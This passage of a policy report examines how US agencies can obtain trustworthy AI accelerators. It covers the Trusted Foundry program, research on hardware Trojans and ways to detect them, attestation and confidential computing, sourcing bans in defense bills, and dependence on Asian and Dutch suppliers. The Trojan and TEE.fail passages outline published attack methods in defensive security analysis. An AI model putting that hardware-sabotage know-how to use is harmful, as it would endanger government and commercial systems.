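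The committee hoped that AI tools could cut a design team of 300 to 400 people to 30 or 40. In this example, that would bring the design cost down to about $3,500 per military chip.

### Riding on commercial production

Because of economics like these, the committee wanted the Pentagon to rely on commercial plants, even if that meant looser security controls. As long as foreign companies lead, the committee wrote, the Pentagon can have trusted chips or the most advanced ones, but "it cannot have both in the same chip".

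The committee wanted guaranteed access to at least one leading-edge, high-volume commercial foundry in the US for the next 10 to 20 years. A plant stays at the leading edge for three to five years, so that means paying for two to seven generations of technology. Congress funded the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip plants, for five years.

One of the committee's ideas was for the Pentagon to pay a percentage of the cost of a new process or plant and get a guaranteed claim on the same percentage of its output. The company could sell that capacity to anyone in normal times, but in an emergency it would have to fill military orders first. The committee thought majority government ownership would be excessive because the military would never need more than a small part of a commercial plant's output.

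Delay was another problem. Engineers quickly designed a chip the Air Force wanted for jam-resistant GPS, but the Air Force then spent years on the administrative process to justify using one of two American suppliers. Neither supplier was making the most advanced chips available.

### What the program offers now

In 2023 GlobalFoundries won a new ten-year Pentagon contract, the third in a row for the trusted foundry business. It started at $17.3 million and has a ceiling of $3.1 billion. Even the full $3.1 billion would cover less than a sixth of the $20 billion plant in the example. IBM still has a role, with a $576 million, ten-year contract to set up trusted production inside commercial plants, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics.

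Also in 2023, DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, for 12-nanometer chips (Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023)). The company had stopped trying to develop more advanced chips five years earlier, and leading foundries were already making 3-nanometer chips. The National Academies committee reported in 2024 that access to the 12-nanometer line had so far been quite limited.

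DMEA had accredited 83 suppliers by September 2023, including 16 foundries, and Glum counted 81 suppliers in 2024. Besides GlobalFoundries, the suppliers include SkyWater, which has a chip plant in Minnesota and a packaging site in Florida, both Category 1A (Defense and Munitions' *SkyWater Technology*). Sandia National Laboratories, a government lab in New Mexico, can make classified chips. NDIA's 2024 chart of trusted processes runs from 3,000 nanometers down to 12 and lists none at 10, 7 or 5.

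There is little public sign that this had changed by 2026. DMEA's program page, which uses the name "Department of War" and so dates from after September 2025, still advertises "leading edge foundry services" but doesn't name a process. The Pentagon is also helping another American foundry toward "full Trusted foundry status", according to NCMS's project announcement *Optimization of Microelectronics for Improved Maintenance and Sustainment*, but that work is on radiation-resistant chips rather than finer processes. Intel's work for the Pentagon on more advanced processes is separate.

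Glum says the military mostly uses chips made with older processes, roughly in the 28- to 45-nanometer range, and weapons stay in service for decades after commercial companies stop making their parts. DMEA has a small plant for obsolete chips. It spent $32.4 million on the plant between 2014 and mid-2019 and made five batches of wafers for customers, or about $6.5 million per batch. The National Academies committee thought this might be a modest price if it kept an important weapon working. The committee was more worried about drones and munitions, which need efficient chips to run AI on little power.

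### Why it never covered AI accelerators

A Pentagon instruction requires programs to use an accredited supplier for chips that are "custom-designed, custom-manufactured, or tailored" for a specific military use. It applies to Pentagon offices rather than contractors, so an office has to write the requirement into its contracts. The Pentagon can also grant waivers. Ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the chips the military buys, are exempt. Only about 2% of the Pentagon's chips come from trusted suppliers.

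It makes sense to treat custom chips differently. If a foundry makes a chip for one missile, a saboteur there knows what the chip is for, and its design may reveal how the missile works. A foundry that makes a million identical processors usually can't tell which ones will end up in a missile.

AI accelerators are commercial chips, so the program never covered them. Nvidia sells the same processor to the NSA as to a cloud company, so a saboteur at the foundry would have to tamper with everyone's chips to reach the NSA's. This protection is weaker later in the supply chain, because whoever assembles or ships a rack for a classified data center may well know who the customer is.

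Officials also didn't expect commercial chips to be hard to get. In 2006 the Defense Science Board distinguished military-specific chips from the commercial leading-edge chips that weapons need to perform well. It thought American plants could meet the Pentagon's needs for the next 10 to 20 years if supplies from Asia were cut off. Because labor is a small part of the cost of making chips, it reasoned, Asian plants weren't much cheaper. It didn't foresee how heavily other governments would subsidize their plants. The US share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from 16% in 2007 to 10% in 2022. For processes finer than 10 nanometers, which frontier accelerators use, the US share in 2022 was zero.

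## How can the government tell whether a chip is safe to use?

No test can prove that nobody has tampered with a chip. The government can make tampering harder, look for signs of it and limit the damage an altered chip could do. These defenses work fairly well against fake parts and altered software but badly against a circuit hidden inside a modern accelerator, which would be extremely hard to find. There is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry hiding such a circuit, though, and most publicly known attacks happened after the chips left the factory.

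### Which attacks have actually happened

Someone could change a few transistors during design or manufacturing so that the chip misbehaves when it receives a secret signal. Engineers call this a hardware Trojan. Glum gives a kill switch, a backdoor and covert data capture as examples.

Researchers have built working Trojans. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*, Yang and colleagues (2016) added one tiny circuit to a processor and had the chip manufactured. The circuit collects a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches. An unusual sequence of instructions fully charges it, and the circuit then flips a bit that gives the attacker's program control of the machine. In ordinary use the charge leaks away, so routine tests don't trigger the circuit. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker and colleagues (2013) worked out an attack that adds no circuitry. It changes the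 chemical treatment of a few transistors in a random number generator, which makes encryption keys easy to guess even though the generator's output still passes standard tests.

Evidence from chips in real use is much weaker. In 2012 British researchers Skorobogatov and Woods found an undocumented way into a programmable chip sold for military systems. Its American maker, Microsemi, denied building a backdoor, and a leftover test feature is a more likely explanation than sabotage. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards.

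Counterfeit chips are common, and most are old or cheap chips relabeled and resold as something better. Senate investigators reported in 2012 that they had found about 1,800 cases, involving more than a million suspect parts, in the military supply chain over two years. The Government Accountability Office bought 16 military-grade parts online the same year, and none was genuine. In 2024 a federal court sentenced a Florida man to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment, some of which had reached the military. Fake Nvidia accelerators are probably a smaller risk for an agency that buys complete racks from established server makers, but each rack depends on many cheaper parts, such as power controllers and storage drives, that are easier to fake.

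The best-known case of tampering in shipment comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installing surveillance devices and sending it on. In 2024 Israel used front companies to sell Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives inside. Both operations worked because the attacker knew who the customer was. An attacker who knows that a rack is going to a classified data center could target it in the same way.

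Attackers also target firmware, the software built into a device that runs before or beneath its operating system. Many servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reprogram them remotely. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that attackers were skipping the login on these small computers by exploiting a flaw in widely used firmware from the company AMI. A closed network keeps out most people who could exploit such a flaw, but it also slows updates, because someone has to physically carry them in.

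Leaks of data during computation have mostly appeared in laboratories. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlebnikov, 2024) showed that one program could read what another had left in the memory of some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm graphics chips, including enough to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. Nvidia's chips weren't affected. Such an attack matters more on a machine that several agencies share than on one that a single team uses.

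### Cutting a chip open

The most direct way to find a Trojan is to strip the chip down, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design file. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested this on four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes, using their original design files. One team made 40 small changes to the files so that they no longer matched the chips. A second team, which didn't know where the changes were, found 37. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. The comparison software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small blocks of transistors that make up a circuit.

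That is a good result for chips of this kind, but it would be hard to repeat on an AI accelerator, which has far more cells and much smaller features. If a tenth of Rubin's 336 billion transistors were in ordinary logic cells of ten transistors each, the chip would have about 3.4 billion such cells, and the same error rate would produce more than a million false alarms. Better microscopes and software would reduce that number, but the three misses on the 28-nanometer chip suggest that detection gets harder as features shrink.

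This inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. The size of the sample depends on how many chips the attacker altered:

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of including an altered one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The figures assume a large shipment and an inspection that never misses a change. If a saboteur alters the masks, every chip made with them has the Trojan, and one good inspection could find it. If someone swaps a few accelerators on the way to the NSA, sampling is nearly useless. Sampling is therefore better for detecting tampering at the foundry than during delivery.

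A full check of an Nvidia chip requires the design file, which Nvidia owns. Nvidia would have to do the check itself or give the government some of its most valuable secrets. An agency could instead compare two accelerators, but that would miss any change present in both.

### Testing a chip without destroying it

Factories test every chip by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. This catches defects, but a Trojan that activates only on a secret signal can pass. If the signal is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and a machine trying a billion per second would need up to 585 years to find it.

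Other tests look for physical traces that a dormant Trojan leaves, such as small changes in power use or radio emissions. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) aimed a radio signal at a chip and measured the reflection, which changes slightly with the circuits inside. They trained their detector on one programmable chip and tested it on nine other copies of the same chip. For several kinds of Trojan, it flagged every measurement taken with a Trojan present and raised no false alarms.

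Ten copies are too few to show much about a detector's reliability. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of clean chips would still have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms on nine of them. The researchers also had a copy they knew was clean, which the buyer of a foreign-made accelerator doesn't have. And an accelerator is much larger and uses far more power than the chip they tested, so the signal from a few extra transistors would be harder to detect above the noise.

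It's easier to find a Trojan before manufacture, while the design is still code. *PEARL* (2025), a University of Missouri paper, found that a large language model could tell clean code from tampered code with 97% accuracy on standard test designs. If a chip company bought 1,000 blocks of code from outside suppliers and one block had a Trojan, a model that was right 97% of the time on both kinds would probably flag the bad block and about 30 clean ones. Engineers could check those 31 blocks by hand. But real attackers may hide Trojans better than the people who write test designs, and the method can't detect anything a foundry adds later.

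### Splitting the work between two plants

A foundry can't easily sabotage or copy a design that it never sees in full. In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring without knowing how the pieces connect, and a trusted plant adds the upper layers. The trusted plant can use older, cheaper equipment because the upper wires are much thicker.

The first foundry can often guess the missing connections. Design software puts connected parts close together, so loose wire ends near each other probably connect. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran et al., 2013) used this to recover 96% of the missing connections in a set of test circuits. Designers can add misleading connections, but this makes the chip larger and slower.

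The Pentagon could use split manufacturing for its own custom chips, but not for an accelerator that Nvidia designs and orders from a foundry. Even if Nvidia agreed, two plants would have to line up their layers almost perfectly on an expensive wafer, and many of the chips might be ruined.

### Cryptographic proof of identity and software

An agency can use attestation to check a finished AI chip's identity and firmware without opening it. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and keeps a signed record of the matching public key. When the chip starts, its hardware computes a short fingerprint of its firmware. The agency sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint together with its secret key. The agency then checks the signature against the manufacturer's record, and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. The random number prevents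 an attacker from replaying an old answer.

A correct answer is strong evidence that the chip came from Nvidia and is running firmware that Nvidia approved. That covers most counterfeits, swapped chips and altered firmware, which are the better-documented threats. It won't reveal a Trojan that was in the silicon before the chip got its key, or a flaw in approved firmware. A closed site can't look up Nvidia's current lists online, so it also has to bring them in.

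Attestation also fails if someone steals the keys. In 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and took two of its software-signing certificates, which criminals used to make malware look like genuine Nvidia software. Those certificates were for ordinary programs rather than attestation, but in both cases the buyer depends on the maker to keep its keys secret. Some proposals for checking the location of exported chips would rely on the same kind of signature.

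### Keeping data secret while the chip works on it

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from whoever runs the machine. On the H100, Nvidia's first accelerator to offer this, the customer's data travels encrypted between the general-purpose processor and the accelerator, which decrypts it internally. The accelerator's hardware stops outside software from reading its memory. Before sending data, the customer uses attestation to check that these protections are on.

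Confidential computing has a fairly small effect on speed. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) compared language models running with the protection on and off. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for the largest models. Nearly all of it came from moving data in and out of the accelerator, which takes up a smaller share of the time when the model is large.

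Someone with physical access to a server might still get around confidential computing. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to record traffic between a server's processor and its ordinary memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, which let them make an unprotected machine look protected and get around Nvidia's confidential computing as well. The attacker has to open the server and connect a device to it, so a guarded room is a good defense. Confidential computing is most useful in a rented data center, where the customer doesn't control the room, but physical attacks are also most plausible there.

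None of this would stop a leak that a foundry had built into the accelerator. On a classified network, the lack of an outside connection is probably the better protection, although a Trojan could still corrupt results or shut the machine down.

### Can evidence replace a trusted plant?

For most of the past two decades, the Pentagon relied on accredited plants for its custom chips. It has begun to look for measured evidence about the chips themselves, an approach it calls quantifiable assurance. A program would gather evidence at each stage, such as checks on the design files, the foundry's measurements of its wafers, test results and records of who handled the parts. It would then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for that use. In 2022 the NSA published guidance with three levels of assurance, which require more protection the more harm a subverted chip could do, so a chip in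 a nuclear weapon needs more than one in a training simulator.

The National Academies committee wanted the Pentagon to keep developing this program because it would allow chips from more sources. It also wanted program managers to have more authority to weigh security risks against benefits, with expert advice. But it described the program as a demonstration project and said the Pentagon still lacked a comprehensive approach.

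Glum, who used to run the Pentagon office that accredits suppliers, prefers accreditation because he argues that it settles the question before manufacture starts, while reviewing each part afterward could delay programs by years. He points out that the Pentagon knows very little about its own supply chain, because a part can come from a supplier five to twenty levels below the main contractor. Some buyers use layers of purchasing companies to hide who the customer is, partly because export-control rules keep them from giving a foreign supplier full specifications. This may protect against a targeted attack, but it makes records of who handled a part much harder to collect.

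I think Glum is probably right about custom chips made with older processes, which the accredited plants can already make. But as far as is publicly known, those plants make nothing finer than 12 nanometers, so accreditation can't help with AI accelerators. The Pentagon has to rely on evidence that those chips are safe, or not use them.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies under suspicion, and a foundry that added a Trojan could also falsify its measurements. The government can reduce this risk by having independent inspectors check random samples, or by comparing chips from two plants if the maker uses more than one. Accreditation doesn't rule out a dishonest insider. Glum also says that making a chip in America doesn't by itself make it trustworthy, which matters because politicians often treat the two as the same.

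For accelerators, the most useful steps are probably buying from the maker or an authorized seller, guarding the shipment, checking attestation on arrival and keeping the firmware up to date. These fairly ordinary steps cover the attacks with the best evidence and cost little compared with the hardware.

### Judging chips by where they come from

Congress has mostly chosen a simpler rule and banned chips from certain makers. Section 5949 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban takes effect on December 23, 2027. Officials can add other companies with ties to the governments of China or certain other countries, and agencies can get waivers.

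A ban is easier to apply than a laboratory test, and it doesn't require anyone to find a Trojan. It may also be sensible if the government thinks a Chinese company would have to help the Chinese government in a war. But it doesn't protect against tampering by anyone else. It also requires contractors to know whose chips are in their products, and a server contains memory, storage drives and small controllers from many suppliers.

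In 2026 lawmakers proposed many more rules of this kind. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists sourcing bans and supply-chain risk frameworks among the reforms in that year's defense bills. When the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House, 2026), or H.R. 8800, came out of committee in June, it had sections on counterfeit electronic parts and on banning the Pentagon's use of Chinese-made optical fiber. Another section calls for a report on whether defense purchases should come with a bill of materials, a list of every component. Such a list might do more for security than some of the bans, since it would address the problem Glum describes.

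The most disputed rule for AI hardware is section 2825, "Restrictions on data facility equipment placed on facilities leased from the Department of Defense". According to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026), it would bar companies that lease military land for commercial data centers from installing or operating equipment with certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors, chipsets or other parts that the Pentagon considers a security risk because of where they were made. The 2027 ban doesn't seem to apply to these companies, since it covers government purchases and they buy their own equipment.

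The sponsor, Representative Cory Mills, said the measure would protect bases from Chinese components and help American businesses. The trade association for American circuit board makers, whose members would sell the replacement boards, praised the measure and said its members "stand ready to build trusted and secure supply chains" (Quesada, 2026, *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*).

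In June a senior Army official objected that American industry didn't yet make some of the necessary components and that the restrictions would discourage companies from investing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). By late July the Army was warning that the measure could put more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment at risk. The Army wants these data centers, so it has a reason to stress the drawbacks. Both sides could still be right, because a company can be ready to build a supply chain without having one. Congress gave suppliers five years to prepare for the 2027 ban, and a similar delay might meet much of the Army's objection.

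The rule's security benefit also depends on what the data center does. If it runs commercial work on the edge of a base, a Chinese circuit board is mainly a risk to the company's customers, unless the board could be used to observe the base or reach a military network. If the Pentagon plans to rely on the data center in a war, the risk of someone disabling it is a much better reason for the rule.

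The House passed H.R. 8800 on July 22 (Speaker Johnson's office, *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), and the Senate has its own bill, S. 4784 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). As of mid-November, negotiators had yet to merge the two, and the main obstacles were total defense spending and the conflict with Iran (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected the defense policy bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). If Congress doesn't finish before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire, and supporters of section 2825 will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

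## How much of the AI chip supply chain is in the United States?

American companies design nearly all the accelerators that US agencies buy, mostly with American software. Most of the manufacturing happens in Asia. In early December 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, was making advanced processor wafers in volume at its Arizona plant, but any that needed advanced packaging still had to go to Asia for it.

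### The chain, link by link

| Link | Leading companies | Where most of the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon (all US) | US, with large teams in Israel, India and Taiwan |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, US-based) | US |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany and light sources from California |
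| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel and others far behind | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (US) | Taiwan, Mexico and the US |

The three design software companies together hold about three-quarters of their market. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest layers of a leading-edge chip.

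TSMC took 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9%, China's SMIC 5.4%, and GlobalFoundries, the Pentagon's main trusted supplier, 3.2%. Those figures include old and cheap chips. TSMC makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and Samsung and Intel make the rest.

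Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix shipped 62% of it in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. Those shares have probably shifted since, because Samsung was then struggling to get Nvidia's approval for its newest memory. Micron is American, but it has made its high-bandwidth memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan.

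### If Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands were cut off

Losing Taiwan would stop nearly all production of new frontier accelerators. Server makers could keep assembling racks for a few weeks or months from chips they already have. TSMC held 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), but much of that would be half-finished wafers inside plants that nobody could reach.

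Samsung and Intel couldn't quickly replace TSMC. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process and have to redo much of the work for another's, which usually takes a year or more. Neither company has nearly as much capacity as TSMC, and a new plant takes two to four years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than three years from groundbreaking to volume production. Supply would therefore probably stay far below normal for at least three years.

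The Arizona plant could keep making wafers for a while, but TSMC couldn't package them into accelerators. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico and might take some of the work after a redesign. Server assembly would recover first, since Taiwanese companies already have factories in Mexico and Texas, though many of a rack's smaller parts also come from Taiwan.

A cutoff of South Korea would leave AI processors short of memory. If Micron had been supplying 21% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and became the only supplier, the industry could build about a fifth as many accelerators. It could instead put less memory on each one, but a Rubin would then have about 60 gigabytes rather than 288, less than the H100 had in 2022. Micron could switch production lines from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory within perhaps a year, at a high cost to buyers of laptops and phones. Full recovery would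 again require new plants, which take years to build.

Losing the Netherlands would have a slower effect. Installed machines would keep running, but more would break down over time without ASML's spare parts and engineers. New plants would have no machines to install. A cutoff of a few months would delay the next generation of plants, while one of several years would more or less freeze the world's leading-edge capacity. No other company sells a substitute, and ASML needed about two decades to bring extreme ultraviolet machines to market.

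US companies could still design chips after any of these cutoffs, but they would have nowhere to get them made. The three risks also aren't equally likely. China openly threatens Taiwan, and North Korea threatens South Korea, while the Netherlands is a NATO ally, where trouble would more likely come from a policy dispute or an accident.

### Why chips ran short in 2026

The AI chip supply chain had no spare capacity in 2026, even though every country in it was still trading. Electrical power for data centers was the usual limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, but by May 2026 the limit was the supply of chips, according to CNAS. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion that year, mostly in AI infrastructure, and their suppliers couldn't keep up.

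For years AI companies could get more chips by outbidding phone makers for production slots at TSMC. But AI computing capacity was growing more than threefold a year, and eventually few slots were left. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make Nvidia's Rubin and Google's newer TPUs, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year they were running near or above 100%, partly because TSMC was putting off maintenance.

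CNAS traces the shortage to investment decisions made several years earlier. During the pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to secure supply. Manufacturers expanded to meet this inflated demand and lost money when it disappeared. Memory makers were especially wary of expanding again because booms and busts had already cut their industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the big memory companies therefore spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI chips took off. The dust-free clean rooms where chips are made take years to build, so the supply in 2026 depended largely on investments made around 2023.

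Memory is in short supply partly because high-bandwidth memory uses so much of the industry's capacity. A gigabyte of it takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory in one Vera Rubin rack use capacity that could have made 62 to 83 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for roughly 4,000 to 5,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Some ordinary memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

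Packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023, but TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity a lot. By spring 2026 analysts called that capacity "tight but easing". Packaging still seems to have held back Google, since it was reportedly why analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

Much of CNAS's evidence for a shortage consists of statements by executives who had reasons to stress it, because some sell chips and others were trying to persuade suppliers to build more plants. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was nervous about whether the demand was real. Rental prices are better evidence. The H100 is an old chip that should have become cheaper to rent each year, but in early 2026 it cost more than it had several years before, which suggests that customers couldn't get enough newer chips.

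CNAS expected the shortage to last through at least the end of 2026, and later figures suggest it will last longer. In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, about twice what it spent in 2024. It plans to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). But its revenue was still growing 41% a year in the third quarter. At a ceremony in Arizona on December 4, TSMC's C.C. Wei joked to customers that there were no more wafers to share, and AMD's chief executive asked from the stage for more. The head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could continue until 2030.

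### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona plant has produced 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. Its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. The city has an interest in presenting the plant favorably, but customers' volumes also suggest that it works well. Apple's chief executive said in December that the plant would make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and AMD said it had shipped millions of server processors made there. TSMC's Arizona careers page describes output only as "tens of thousands" of wafers per month.

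TSMC's first Arizona plant can make some AI accelerators. Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, and Blackwell is the generation that the intelligence agencies were asking for in May 2026. Rubin, the next generation, needs the 3-nanometer process, which TSMC doesn't yet run in Arizona. TSMC expects to start high-volume production with that process at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter of 2027. By then Nvidia will probably be selling Rubin's successor, so Arizona is about a generation behind on accelerators.

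In December 2026, TSMC still did all its advanced packaging in Asia, Mint reported. A Blackwell processor could therefore be designed in California, fabricated on a wafer in Arizona, flown to Taiwan to be packaged with memory from South Korea, and shipped back to the US in a server. TSMC had started early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant by April, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Its largest packaging expansion is in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

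TSMC's later Arizona plants are further off. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the third plant in September 2027, and in July 2026 it was still preparing the site for the fourth, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). It broke ground on the fifth plant on December 4.

At that ceremony Wei mentioned a $100 billion investment, and President Trump said this brought TSMC's total to $365 billion. The company then clarified that the $100 billion was already part of the $265 billion it had announced by July, according to *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History* (Stein, 2026). These totals are planned spending, and Wei said in July that the schedule would depend on the market.

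If TSMC builds everything it has announced, about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometers and finer will be in Arizona and most of the rest in Taiwan, where it is building 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants. Overseas plants cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later.

### Texas

Samsung has made older chips in Austin since the 1990s and has been equipping a much more advanced plant in nearby Taylor. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for Samsung to make its next AI chips there. The chips are for cars, robots and Tesla's own computers, so the plant helps the government only indirectly. Samsung's share of the foundry market fell from 6.5% to 5.9% between the first and second quarters of 2026, which suggests the Taylor plant wasn't yet contributing much.

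TSMC has also sent teams to look at sites in Texas. It has held early talks about Terafab, the chip plant Elon Musk is planning with Tesla and SpaceX. Wei says TSMC would have to run any plant it took part in, but Musk says Terafab will run its own. Musk is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits that date is very uncertain.

### Intel's 18A process

Intel is the only American company that both designs and makes leading-edge chips, so it matters more to the Pentagon than one would expect from its foundry sales. Until recently, Intel used 18A, its most advanced process in production, almost entirely for its own products.

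On November 18, 2026, Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said the company had signed its first outside customer for its 18A process. Intel's technology chief said the deal is for an improved version, 18A-P, which entered early low-volume production in June. Intel hasn't named the customer or given the size of the deal, and ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) points out that the announcement was a single sentence spoken at a conference. Trade reports had said a year earlier that Microsoft would use 18A for an AI chip, so the customer might not be new.

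Tan also said 18A yields had reached about 70%, up from "horrible" levels when he took over in March 2025. That is clear progress, but what it means for AI chips depends on the size of the chip he had in mind. Suppose 70% of chips measuring one square centimeter have no defects. An accelerator die is about eight times as large, so only about 6% (0.7⁸) would have none. The usable share would be a good deal higher, because designers make many flawed dies usable by switching off the damaged parts. A 70% yield is much more impressive if Tan meant a large server chip.

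Packaging may be Intel's better opportunity for now. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Microsoft is the first publicly named customer for EMIB, Intel's most advanced packaging technology. EMIB connects neighboring chips through small slivers of silicon set into the base beneath them. If Intel could package accelerators at scale, wafers made in Arizona might not need to leave the country to be packaged, although the memory would still come from abroad.

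Tan said in late October that Intel can't meet demand for its own products either, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. The company warned of a revenue shortfall caused partly by supply problems.

### The defense programs built on Intel

The Pentagon and Intel have worked on three programs that go beyond the older Trusted Foundry model, which stopped at 12 nanometers.

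The Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial program (RAMP-C), which started in October 2021, gives defense contractors access to Intel's 18A manufacturing process. Intel first developed the process and the ready-made circuit blocks that outside designers need, then brought in Boeing and Northrop Grumman. In the third phase, which began in April 2024, contractors started sending finished designs to the plant to be made into test chips. Two smaller defense companies, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined in that phase.

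When Intel announced those two companies in early 2025, it said the third phase showed that 18A was ready for high-volume manufacturing. That claim seems to have been premature, since Tan took over at about the same time and found the yields horrible. In May 2026, four and a half years into the program, Chew, who runs Intel's government business, still described the contractors' work as "early prototypes". This isn't necessarily a failure, because defense chips take years to design and test.

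SHIP (State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging) covers the packaging step. A contractor can design one small custom chip for the secret part of a system and have Intel package it with standard commercial chips. This avoids designing a large chip from scratch, and fewer people see the sensitive circuit. This approach should especially suit radars and electronic warfare equipment, which need both unusual functions and a lot of ordinary computing.

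The Secure Enclave is the largest of the three. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the CHIPS Act to expand protected production of leading-edge chips for defense. Bean and Kuehn, in *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, call it "a necessary but insufficient first step" and expect it to meet only part of the military's need for AI chips. They estimate that military and aerospace chip sales were between $6.84 billion and $25 billion in 2023, or 1.3% to 4.7% of all chip sales, so Intel, like other chipmakers, has reason to put commercial customers first.

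These programs help the Pentagon get custom chips but do little for an agency waiting for Blackwell racks, because they don't supply Nvidia accelerators, which TSMC makes.

### Grants, shares and loans

TSMC's CHIPS Act award, completed in November 2024, was up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for three Arizona plants, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The grants were about 10% of the $65 billion TSMC then planned to spend, and are 2.5% of the current $265 billion. The later expansion has more to do with American customers' orders and a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade deal for the July announcement. Other awards went to Samsung for Texas, to Micron for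 memory plants in Idaho and New York, and to SK Hynix for a memory packaging plant in Indiana. The Micron and SK Hynix awards address the weakest part of the American supply chain, but both companies expect first output in 2027 or later.

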